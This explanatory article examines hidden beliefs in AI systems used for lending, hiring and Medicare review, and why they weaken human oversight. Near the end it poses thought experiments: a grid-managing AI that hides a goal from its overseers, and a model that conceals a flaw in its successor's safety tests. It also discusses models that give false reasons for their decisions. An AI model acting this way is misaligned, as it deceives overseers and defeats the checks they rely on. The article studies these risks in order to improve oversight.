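# Hidden beliefs in AI systems used for high-stakes decisions: why detecting them matters for oversight

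## What is a hidden belief in an AI system?

An AI system has a hidden belief when it represents something as true or likely, and this affects what it does, but it does not express the belief in its answers or written reasoning. For example, a system that assesses loan applications might infer from an applicant's spending that he is about to lose his job. It might then refuse the loan because of that inference but give only his short credit history as the reason.

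Cases like this matter most in high-stakes decisions, such as those in lending, hiring and medical screening, where errors can cause serious or irreversible harm to one or many people. Oversight means people checking, correcting or stopping what an AI system does, and much of it consists of reading the system's outputs. Computer scientists and philosophers have both studied whether a system can represent more than it outputs, mostly in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

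### How a language model produces text

A language model computes which piece of text is likely to come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains the steps using the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the prompt into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a long series of computations called layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers for "Orleans" reflect the "New" before it. A small neural network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token, high for "Louisiana" and very low for "banana". A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the prompt, and the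 computation runs again.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers with access to a model can read every activation, change any of them and see the effect on the output, which nobody can do with a human brain. But they have no general way to tell what the activations stand for.

Developers train a model in two phases. In pre-training, they give it the opening of a passage and adjust its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. They repeat this over a large part of the internet. Fine-tuning then adapts the model for use. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more probable. Pre-training favours the text that would actually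 have come next, while human feedback favours answers that raters approve of. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that the result is a model better at telling users "what they want to hear".

Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Each token becomes input for the next step, so the text helps the model compute the answer, much as notes on paper help a person through a long sum. The text may still be an incomplete record of the computation, because the same layers of activations produce every word of it and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it includes everything that influenced it.

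### Belief as a job that a state does

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) describes two common readings of the word "belief". On the epistemic reading, to believe something is to hold it as true. On the functionalist reading, a belief is an internal representation that tracks the world and guides action. The functionalist definition suits machines because researchers can test whether a system has such a representation.

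Herrmann and Levinstein turn this into four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Their accuracy requirement is that what a researcher decodes from the representation should be mostly true on questions the model ought to get right, such as the capital of France. If true beliefs do not help explain why the model performs well, there is little reason to say it has beliefs. But a method can easily reach high accuracy by accident. In earlier work, the two philosophers re-examined a method that scored well on plain statements such as "Penguins can fly". When they added negated statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which showed that it had not been detecting truth.

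Coherence is how well the decoded beliefs fit together. A method that works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author" should also work on the sentence that joins them, and swapping the two halves should not change the result. Coherence is useful because researchers can test it without knowing whether the sentences are true, but many properties other than truth, such as "most Westerners believe this", are coherent in the same way.

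A representation is uniform if it is the same across subjects, so one that works for the sizes of numbers but fails for the locations of cities doesn't qualify. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is for the interpreter's benefit. People want to read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know, which is possible only if a method developed on known facts carries over to those questions. Herrmann and Levinstein also report some weak evidence against uniformity from an earlier study, in which truth seemed to be encoded differently for affirmative and negative statements about cities.

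Use is the requirement that the model rely on the representation when it produces its output. Suppose a researcher tells a model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. The researcher then alters the activations that represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they represent this claim as false. If the model switches to recommending the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. This requirement matters most for oversight because a representation cannot distort a decision unless it influences the model's output.

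In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) defines terms for what a belief detector would have to find. A propositional attitude is a stance, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence, towards a proposition, such as *it is hot outside*. A detector would have to identify both the proposition and the attitude. Active concepts alone don't settle the proposition, since a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The system could also believe a proposition, aim at it or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers also separates occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment and which a neural network would encode in its activations, from dispositional ones, which are stored in its weights without being active. A sleeping person's belief that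 Paris is the capital of France is dispositional.

Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most relevant attitudes. His chess example has four entries: the goal of winning the game, a judgement (held with confidence 0.8) that moving the queen to f8 will win it, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. In these terms, a hidden belief is a judgement that belongs in the log and shaped the action, but does not appear in anything the system wrote. No such log exists for any large model, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

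### Do models have beliefs at all?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to talk about AI systems as having beliefs. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) compares a person and a chatbot that both correctly answer that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The person can look at a map, ask someone or argue the point. The bare model, without the chat program around it, computes which words are likely to follow other words. Shanahan argues that knowing "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowledge of any fact, and that the sentence about Burundi is no different in kind for the bare model.

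Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the target of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model trained to predict text may likewise track truth because that improves its predictions. Whether it does is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the answer may be no.

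The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Shanahan says in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he never meant to settle what models are. He is concerned with when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it becomes more appropriate as a system gains vision, tools and the ability to act and find things out. By that standard, the word is somewhat more appropriate for systems that search records and act on what they find. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more wary, taking up an earlier suggestion by Shanahan and colleagues that a chatbot's dialogue is best understood as role play, in which first-person wording is not evidence of an experiencing subject. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) responds to this general kind of scepticism by comparing AI systems to animals, noting that people ascribe beliefs to dogs without supposing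 that a dog's beliefs are just like theirs.

Oversight can proceed without settling whether an AI system has a mind or is conscious. Chalmers proposes "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind, so that even a thermostat has a representation of the current temperature and a goal for it. An overseer of a lending system needs to know whether some internal state represents "this applicant will default", and whether changing that state would change the decision.

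There is now decent evidence that this thinner notion of belief has predictive value. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models cases from three areas: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per area they made 16 different requests, some for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then assumed that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. For a yes-or-no request $j$ their model is

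$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $a_j = 1$ means the model answers yes, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ give each request its own threshold and its own sensitivity to the belief. Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked the responses correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. So one inferred belief predicts much of what a strong model will do, at least when the question has two possible answers. This is somewhat better than Herrmann and Levinstein expected in 2024, when they doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs.

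Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether changing a model's internal representations changes its answers. They gave two open models questions with a false hint attached, for instance that according to the BBC the capital of France is New York, and tracked how strongly the activations represented "Paris" and "New York" while the model reasoned. Amplifying one of the two concepts moved the final answer to it in 67% to 85% of attempts. They call these representations beliefs, but each represents a single concept, which falls short of a proposition by Chalmers's standard. Still, changing the representation changed what the model did, which is the kind of evidence needed to meet the use requirement.

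### Five ways a belief can stay hidden

In the simplest case, a belief is hidden because nobody asked the model about it. A clinic may ask a model only for a yes or no on whether to test a patient for kidney disease. The model's estimate of how likely the disease is can determine that answer without appearing in it. Asking for the estimate may be enough to reveal it, since Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities capable models state are relatively good measures of the belief inferred from their behaviour.

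A model can also leave a belief out of its stated reasoning. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates, recommends whom to hire and justifies each recommendation. The model might rely on a candidate's race or gender but cite something else in its justification. Because the justification reads well, a reviewer has less reason to look further.

An AI system may deny a belief when a user asks about it directly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Qwen3, a family of Chinese models trained to censor politically sensitive subjects. When asked how policies in Xinjiang have affected Uyghur cultural traditions, a Qwen3 model typically answers that the government protects and promotes them. The models occasionally give the correct facts on such subjects, so Casademunt and colleagues conclude that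 they have the knowledge and have learned to suppress it. An occasional right answer rules out simple ignorance, but it does not prove that the model represents the truth when it outputs the falsehood.

Sometimes asking a model does not help, because it cannot state what its activations encode. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked a model which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The model never gave the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts, although a classifier reading the model's activations ranked that answer above every other candidate.

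Finally, a model may express a belief in some contexts and not in others. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues kept only questions that their models answered correctly when asked plainly. A model that answers "Paris" to the plain question may answer "New York" once the prompt contains the false BBC report. This case is the hardest to classify because the model may still represent Paris as the capital and be deferring to the user, or the new context may have changed its belief.

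### Hidden goals and plain error

A system's beliefs concern how things are, while its goals concern what its actions will tend to bring about. Chalmers gives the example of a system that represents lenders often denying loans to members of some demographic group. If this is a belief, the system has detected a pattern, which might help it flag unfair treatment. If it is a goal, the system will act to increase denials. Finding the belief does not reveal the goal. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, more true beliefs would make an honest system better at informing people and a deceptive system better at deceiving them.

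Distinguishing a hidden belief from a plain error requires separating truthfulness from honesty, which people often confuse. Truthfulness means saying what is true, while honesty means saying what one believes to be true (a formal definition needs more care). A medical model that learned an outdated dose and recommends it is honest but not truthful. If the model represents the correct dose but recommends the outdated one anyway, it is neither honest nor truthful, and only in this case does it have a hidden belief.

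The two recommendations look identical from the outside, and the model's internal states may not distinguish them either. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites work which found that when a model answers wrongly because it has retrieved incorrect knowledge, its internal states are indistinguishable from those behind correct answers. We would expect this if the model believes its wrong answer. It also means that a detector of hidden beliefs will not catch every wrong answer.

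### Measuring hidden knowledge

According to *LUMOS* (2026), studies that train classifiers on activations consistently find an "expression gap" between what models encode and what they output. Gekhman and colleagues gave this gap a definition precise enough to measure. They treat knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs made of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and let $S$ be any method of scoring answers with information from the model. Then

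$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{I}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. $K_q$ is thus the share of pairs in the right order. An external score may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. An internal score may use the activations as well. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by a margin large enough to exclude chance.

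For example, the Volvo question had two correct and four wrong candidate answers, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the candidates by how likely the model was to generate them placed the correct answer higher in three pairs. "BMW" ranked first, probably because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Asking the model whether each candidate was correct, and ranking them by the probability of the reply "True", placed the correct answer higher in five pairs. The internal score came from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from activations whether an answer is correct, and it placed the correct answer higher in all eight.

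Gekhman and colleagues ran the comparison on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. This is a relative improvement, so if the best external score ranked half of the pairs correctly, a typical probe would rank about 70% correctly. It does not mean that models conceal 40% of what they know. The average improvement ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had never generated a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

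The definition compares the internal score with every possible external score, but the study could try only three, so a better way of questioning the models might close part of the gap. For Llama, asking whether an answer was correct already closed much of it. The models were also small, so the 40% figure may not hold for much larger ones.

Hidden belief also requires more than hidden knowledge in this sense. Gekhman and colleagues showed that the activations contain information that can be used to rank the answers correctly, but they did not test whether the models use it. If a model never gives an answer in 1,000 attempts, that answer has at most very little influence on what the model writes in reply to that question.

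## Why does an unstated belief matter when an AI system helps decide?

*AI Opinions*, an online demonstration by the US nonprofit CivAI, argues that it matters what AI systems believe. These systems already make decisions about hiring, money and healthcare, and people will trust them with more important choices as they become more capable and work with less supervision. Many such choices raise ethical, social and political questions, which makes the models' beliefs "all the more critical".

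The demonstration puts questions of this kind to 20 models. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* describes ten runs of one that asks for a favourite person from a list of four technology executives and Mahatma Gandhi. Nearly every model picked Gandhi, but two recent versions of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, always picked Musk. CivAI adds that a model's answers change with the role a user gives it, so even a direct question is an uncertain guide to what the model will do at work. And a lender asks a model about applicants, not about its opinions. The case for detecting beliefs that a system never states takes a few more steps:

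1. AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions.
2. What a system believes affects the outcomes of those decisions.
3. Some of these beliefs are hidden, and some of the hidden ones are false.
4. People can correct an error only if they can see it or infer it from something they can see.
5. So some errors persist, and they recur wherever a copy of the system meets a similar case.

The first three premises are empirical. Official documents support the claim that AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions. Smolin and Wilder give some support to the claim that beliefs affect outcomes. They found that one inferred degree of belief predicts much of what a strong model does, though they used test cases, not deployed systems. The evidence on whether beliefs stay hidden comes from experiments in which researchers plant an influence on a model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. The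 premise that people can correct only what they can see or infer is close to a truism. But how much they can infer in practice is also an empirical question, and the best objection to the argument starts there.

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a false belief stored in the weights is present in all of them. But a belief that the system forms while reading one applicant's file will recur only where other files or news lead to the same inference.

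### Where AI systems already take part

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, issued guidelines in 2026 to help agencies speed up hiring with AI. A federal hire takes 87 days on average, according to Government Executive's *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (2026). The news site ExecutiveGov reports that the guidelines cover résumé screening, which OPM generally does not treat as a "high-impact" use of AI if an authorised official independently reviews and adopts the output. The government also plans to try AI interviews on applicants to Tech Force, which recruits technologists for two-year posts, according to CBS News.

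OPM argues that AI which highlights the relevant lines of a résumé supports a decision without becoming its basis, provided the official considers the whole application. If he does, the system's beliefs may affect only what he notices first, which is a fair challenge to the claim that those beliefs affect outcomes. But the tool is meant to save time, and if he saves time by reading mainly the highlighted lines, the system's beliefs about relevance determine what he sees.

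The best-documented case in medicine is WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year trial within Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the trial, set out the rules in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). Since January 2026, doctors in six states who give certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, have had to either request approval beforehand or face a review before Medicare pays. Private technology companies carry out both kinds of review with the help of AI and similar tools. A company that turns down a request must give a detailed reason. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times, and can appeal if Medicare then refuses to pay.

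Clinicians employed by the companies review every proposed refusal, according to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet*. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the speed and accuracy of their decisions. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that within weeks of the launch, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes widespread delays and denials of care, along with reports of harm to patients. She writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which sued CMS for the records, so she isn't neutral. Neither account traces a refusal to a hidden belief. A patient would have a hard time telling whether a wrongful refusal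 came from such a belief, a missing document or the company's financial interest in refusing.

CMS says in its notice that some insurers offering Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to ordinary Medicare, already had experience using AI to review requests. Some reported almost instant approvals for treatments with very clear criteria. A federal rule requires a physician or another qualified professional to review any refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

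### An invented example: the loan applicants

Suppose a lender uses an AI system to predict each applicant's chance of default and refuses anyone above 20%. The system comes to believe that one industry is about to collapse, and 60 of the applicants work in it. The belief raises its prediction for each of them from 15% to 22%, so the lender refuses all 60. In each case, the system gives a short credit history as its reason, and all 60 applicants do have one.

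If the belief is false and 15% was the right figure, about 9 of the 60 would have defaulted and about 51 would have repaid.

A loan officer who checks the stated reason finds a short credit history in the file and confirms the refusal. An applicant who complains gets the same answer, and may spend two years building a longer history even though the short one wasn't why the loan was refused. The check fails because it establishes only that the reason is true, when the officer needs to know whether it caused the refusal. She could find out by comparing this applicant with those from other industries whom the lender accepted despite equally short histories. But she would first have to suspect that industry mattered, and the stated reason draws her attention to credit history instead.

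The hidden belief causes trouble even if it is true. In that case, about 13 of the 60 would default, and refusing all 60 follows the lender's own rule. But an applicant who has just signed a contract with an employer in a safer industry has no reason to mention it, because nobody has told her that her current industry is the problem. The lender is also worse off, because a manager who knew about the belief would want to review the loans already made to people in that industry.

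### From one lender to a whole market

If one lender wrongly rejects the 51 good borrowers, they can apply elsewhere. But that will not help if the other lenders use the same system, or different systems that make the same mistakes.

Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

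Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market with real résumés, in which every firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If $n$ firms ranked applicants at random, the share who got no interviews would be $(1-0.25)^n$, or about 0.3% for 20 firms. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share was around 20%. If all 20 firms used a single model that always produced the same ranking, the share would be 75%.

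Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked which phase of training makes models agree. They gave ten open models 760 pairs of realistic but synthetic candidates, each pair competing for one vacancy. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more often than not. If each model's preference were an independent coin flip, about 1% of candidates would be excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% when the models had only been pre-trained and 17.3% after developers had adapted them for use.

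Most of this increase came from closer agreement about qualifications, which is what employers want. But when Bone and colleagues varied the name and graduation date on otherwise identical profiles, the models excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones. People can detect this influence of age only by changing the date and comparing many choices.

These experiments measure shared errors and preferences, which need not come from shared beliefs. The practical importance of these shared errors and preferences is also in dispute. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that using one algorithm throughout a field raises the risk of systemic exclusion, and finds an objection about information stronger. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that about the same number of workers would find jobs with or without shared errors. If so, shared errors affect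 who loses out more than how many do.

When lenders judge independently, one may accept an applicant whom another refused. If she repays, that is some evidence that the refusal was a mistake. But if every lender refuses applicants from an industry because of the same hidden false belief, nobody makes the loans that could show the belief is wrong.

A court in California is now considering how far employers share their screening tools' judgements. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's software applies common screening logic across the many employers who use it, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday replies that the applicants cannot show uniform use of the tools against them (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*).

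### Beliefs about the system's own safety

The system in the lending example may have given the kind of reason that lenders usually give, without intending to conceal anything. *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes a worse, hypothetical case in which an AI system that manages a city's energy grid begins to put its own operational efficiency ahead of the city's needs. Because its overseers would not approve, the system hides this goal from them, and they notice only when problems arise. The post argues that overseers who cannot detect such reasoning may be unable to prevent its results or use it as a signal in training.

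The hidden belief in this story is that the overseers would object if they knew. That belief is true, unlike the one about the collapsing industry. Overseers therefore have reason to look for some true beliefs as well as false ones, because a system that acts on the belief that they would object will behave well exactly where people are looking.

The same thing could happen in AI development. Suppose a company asks a model to review the safety tests for the model's successor. The reviewing model believes the tests miss a serious flaw, but it reports no problems, and the company releases the new model. Unlike a hidden belief that leads to bad loans, this one disables the procedure the company relies on to find flaws of every kind, including other hidden beliefs.

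Both stories are thought experiments, and detection is not the only possible protection against what they describe. One reader of the forum post proposed giving the system short tasks in which seeking power would not help, and withholding information such as the date. Another reader replied that such limits are more restrictive than they seem. For instance, a system that runs an energy grid needs the date to forecast demand.

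### Is it enough to measure outcomes?

An overseer might ignore an AI system's beliefs and judge it only by results, on the argument that bad decisions will show up in the results whatever the system believed.

This works well when outcomes are frequent, quick and visible, and it has worked in parts of medicine. CMS previously required prior approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance journeys, and an evaluation found no adverse effect on patients' use of emergency services, hospital admissions or deaths. The evaluators did not need to know why a reviewer had refused any particular journey.

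The effects of WISeR are harder to judge. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services covered by the trial fell by 19.5%. But Neprash said they cannot yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the AI tools from that of the approval requirement, because both began at the same time. Appeals provide some feedback, and Hanson reports that a company loses its payment for a case when the patient wins on appeal. But CMS learns nothing from appeals about patients who give up.

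A lender can see whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the system wrongly believed that a failing industry was healthy, defaults would rise and the lender would notice, but when it wrongly believes that a healthy industry is failing, the lender loses 51 good loans and its default rate does not rise.

The lender could test its refusals by making some of the loans anyway, but this takes more loans than one might expect. If it lent to all 60 applicants, it should expect 9 defaults if the belief is false and about 13 if it is true. Chance alone typically moves such counts by about 3 in either direction, so 11 defaults would settle nothing. To tell a default rate of 15% from one of 22%, with a 5% risk of error either way, the lender would need roughly

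$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{0.15 \times 0.85} + \sqrt{0.22 \times 0.78}\right)}{0.22 - 0.15}\right)^2 \approx 330$$

loans, where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% of a normal distribution in one tail. The formula assumes that borrowers default independently of each other, which is least likely to hold in a collapsing industry. The lender would also have to wait for the loans to run their course, and by then it would know about the industry anyway.

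Measuring outcomes hardly helps with rare or irreversible decisions. A military system that helps officers judge whether a radar signal is an incoming attack may encounter a real attack once or never, so nobody can calculate its error rate on real attacks. A company that releases a dangerous model may not get a chance to correct the mistake. In these cases, overseers have to find the false belief before anyone acts on it, or keep the system out of the decision.

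Even when results reveal an error, they rarely show its cause. If a lender learns that it refuses too many good borrowers but not that the system is reacting to their industry, it can only guess at what to fix.

### Human officials hide beliefs too

A human loan officer could refuse the same 60 people because of a rumour about their industry and write "short credit history" on every form. Nobody would scan her brain to find the real reason, so it may seem unfair to demand more of an AI system.

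Hidden beliefs are not a general reason to prefer human decisions. In experiments by Bone and colleagues, the models that developers had adapted for use gave more weight to qualifications than the unadapted versions did. How well candidates matched the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in the adapted models' choices, while race, gender and age together explained 1.6%. A model like this may well be fairer than some of the recruiters it replaces.

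But the officer's rumour affects only the applications that reach her desk. Bone and colleagues cite a large study in which US employers called back Black applicants slightly less often than white ones on average, but the gap varied widely from one employer to another. An applicant who meets prejudice at one firm may therefore be treated better at the next. That becomes less likely if the firms all switch to one model, or to several models with similar errors.

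People also have ways to discover each other's hidden beliefs. The officer's colleagues hear her talk about the rumour over lunch, a court can question her under oath, and she could lose her job for lying. A model has no job to lose, and someone who asks it why it refused a loan gets more text from the same kind of computation that produced the first reason.

On the other hand, an overseer can rerun an AI system's decision thousands of times with only the applicant's employer changed, which is impossible with a human officer. Bone and colleagues did much the same with graduation dates. With enough access, the overseer can also read the system's activations. So it is reasonable to ask more of AI systems than of officials, at least where the overseer has such access.

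## Which human checks depend on the system saying what it believes?

The US government relies on officials to review AI assessments of résumés, and Medicare's AI trial relies on clinicians to review every proposed refusal. Lenders also tell refused applicants why they were refused, developers test systems before releasing them, and investigators examine decisions after they have done harm. Each of these checks is weaker when the system acts on a belief it does not state.

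### A person who reviews each recommendation

A reviewer can catch an error if she compares the recommendation with the evidence herself and that evidence includes whatever caused the error. But people often do not make the comparison, and a hidden belief is by definition missing from the reasons she reads.

Psychologists call this second problem automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes evidence of it in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and that the size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

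*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

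These figures allow a rough calculation of what the review was worth. In the set of 40, the suggestions were right 70% of the time. An inexperienced radiologist who reviewed them would be right in about

$$0.7 \times 79.7\% + 0.3 \times 19.8\% \approx 62\%$$

of cases, which is worse than accepting every suggestion unread. A very experienced one would reach about 71%, so even her review would add almost nothing.

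The experiment may make reviewers look worse than they are, because the radiologists were responding to simulated suggestions and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. The experiment also compared wrong advice with right advice, but a comparison with no advice would be more useful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

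*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested how 20 trainee radiologists at two levels of training responded to a language model's risk estimates when judging synthetic breast-imaging cases. The more advanced trainees' odds of being misled by automation bias were about eleven times lower (odds ratio 0.09). With so few participants, the true ratio could be quite different, but the direction matches what Dratsch and colleagues found.

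*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is more encouraging. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the question and little knowledge of it. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own work. A conscientious loan officer may therefore do better than the average participant in these experiments, although the radiologists who did badly were experts too.

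The evidence that explanations improve human checks is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites recent data showing that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. Language models may be especially risky here because their fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations made parole decisions fairer, but that is a different task from spotting a wrong recommendation.

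An explanation helps a reviewer when she can check it and a bad one would fail the check. In the invented lending example, the system refuses applicants because it believes their industry is about to collapse, but gives a short credit history as the reason. The history really is short, so the explanation passes the check, and the officer becomes more confident in a refusal she should have questioned. She is also in a worse position than the radiologists, who had the mammogram in front of them, because nothing in an applicant's file shows whether an industry will collapse.

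She could still help by judging the file before she sees the recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgements by people and AI improves accuracy. Independent judgements would also expose the belief about the industry. If officers judged a random tenth of all applications this way, they would see about six of the 60 refused applications from that industry. They would probably accept most of them, and a manager could notice that these disagreements with the system all came from one industry. The lender would lose some of the time it had hoped to save, but only on a tenth of its files.

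European law will soon set requirements for this kind of review. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* gives the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The supplier must provide the system in a form that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. A system that gave a plausible but false reason would probably satisfy these rules, as long as nobody discovered that the reason was false. Article 14 does not require the reasons a system gives to be the ones that produced its output, although one could argue that an officer who believes a false reason cannot interpret the output correctly. Awareness of automation bias does not help an officer whose careful check confirms the wrong reason.

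These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The earlier dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

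### A reason given to the person affected

People who are refused need to know why so that they can correct a mistake, change what they do or challenge the decision. The reason they receive helps only if it is the one that caused the refusal, and in the lending example it is not.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how the assessment worked, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court hearing her case found clear signs that this account was false, since the information the agency gave her showed very good credit standing.

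The Court of Justice held that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either one. If the real assessment differed from the one the agency reported to CK, the agency must explain how it reached the real one.

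A plausible but false reason fails this standard because it does not describe the procedure the company actually applied. But CK could see that something was wrong because the refusal contradicted a good rating. The loan applicants have a refusal and a reason that fits it, so they see no grounds for complaint. The Vienna court had worried that if people cannot verify an explanation, a company could give them incorrect information and the right would be useless. The Court of Justice ruled that a company which claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling does not let individuals verify everything themselves, but it does let an independent body examine the material. However, a regulator that received a language model's weights would have no general way to read the reasons for a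 refusal from them.

The Court also suggested that it may be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A lender can work this out by rerunning the system with altered data, so it does not have to rely on the system's stated reason. It might find, for example, that changing only the applicant's industry lowers the predicted risk of default from 22% to 15% and turns the refusal into an acceptance.

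Even so, a lender could give a true answer of this kind without revealing what mattered most. For example, a longer credit history might also have lowered the prediction to 19%, just below the lender's limit of 20%. The lender could then truthfully say "You would have got the loan with a longer history" without mentioning the industry. To avoid this, the lender has to change many facts and report the ones with the largest effects. It also has to rerun each version several times if the system's output varies by chance.

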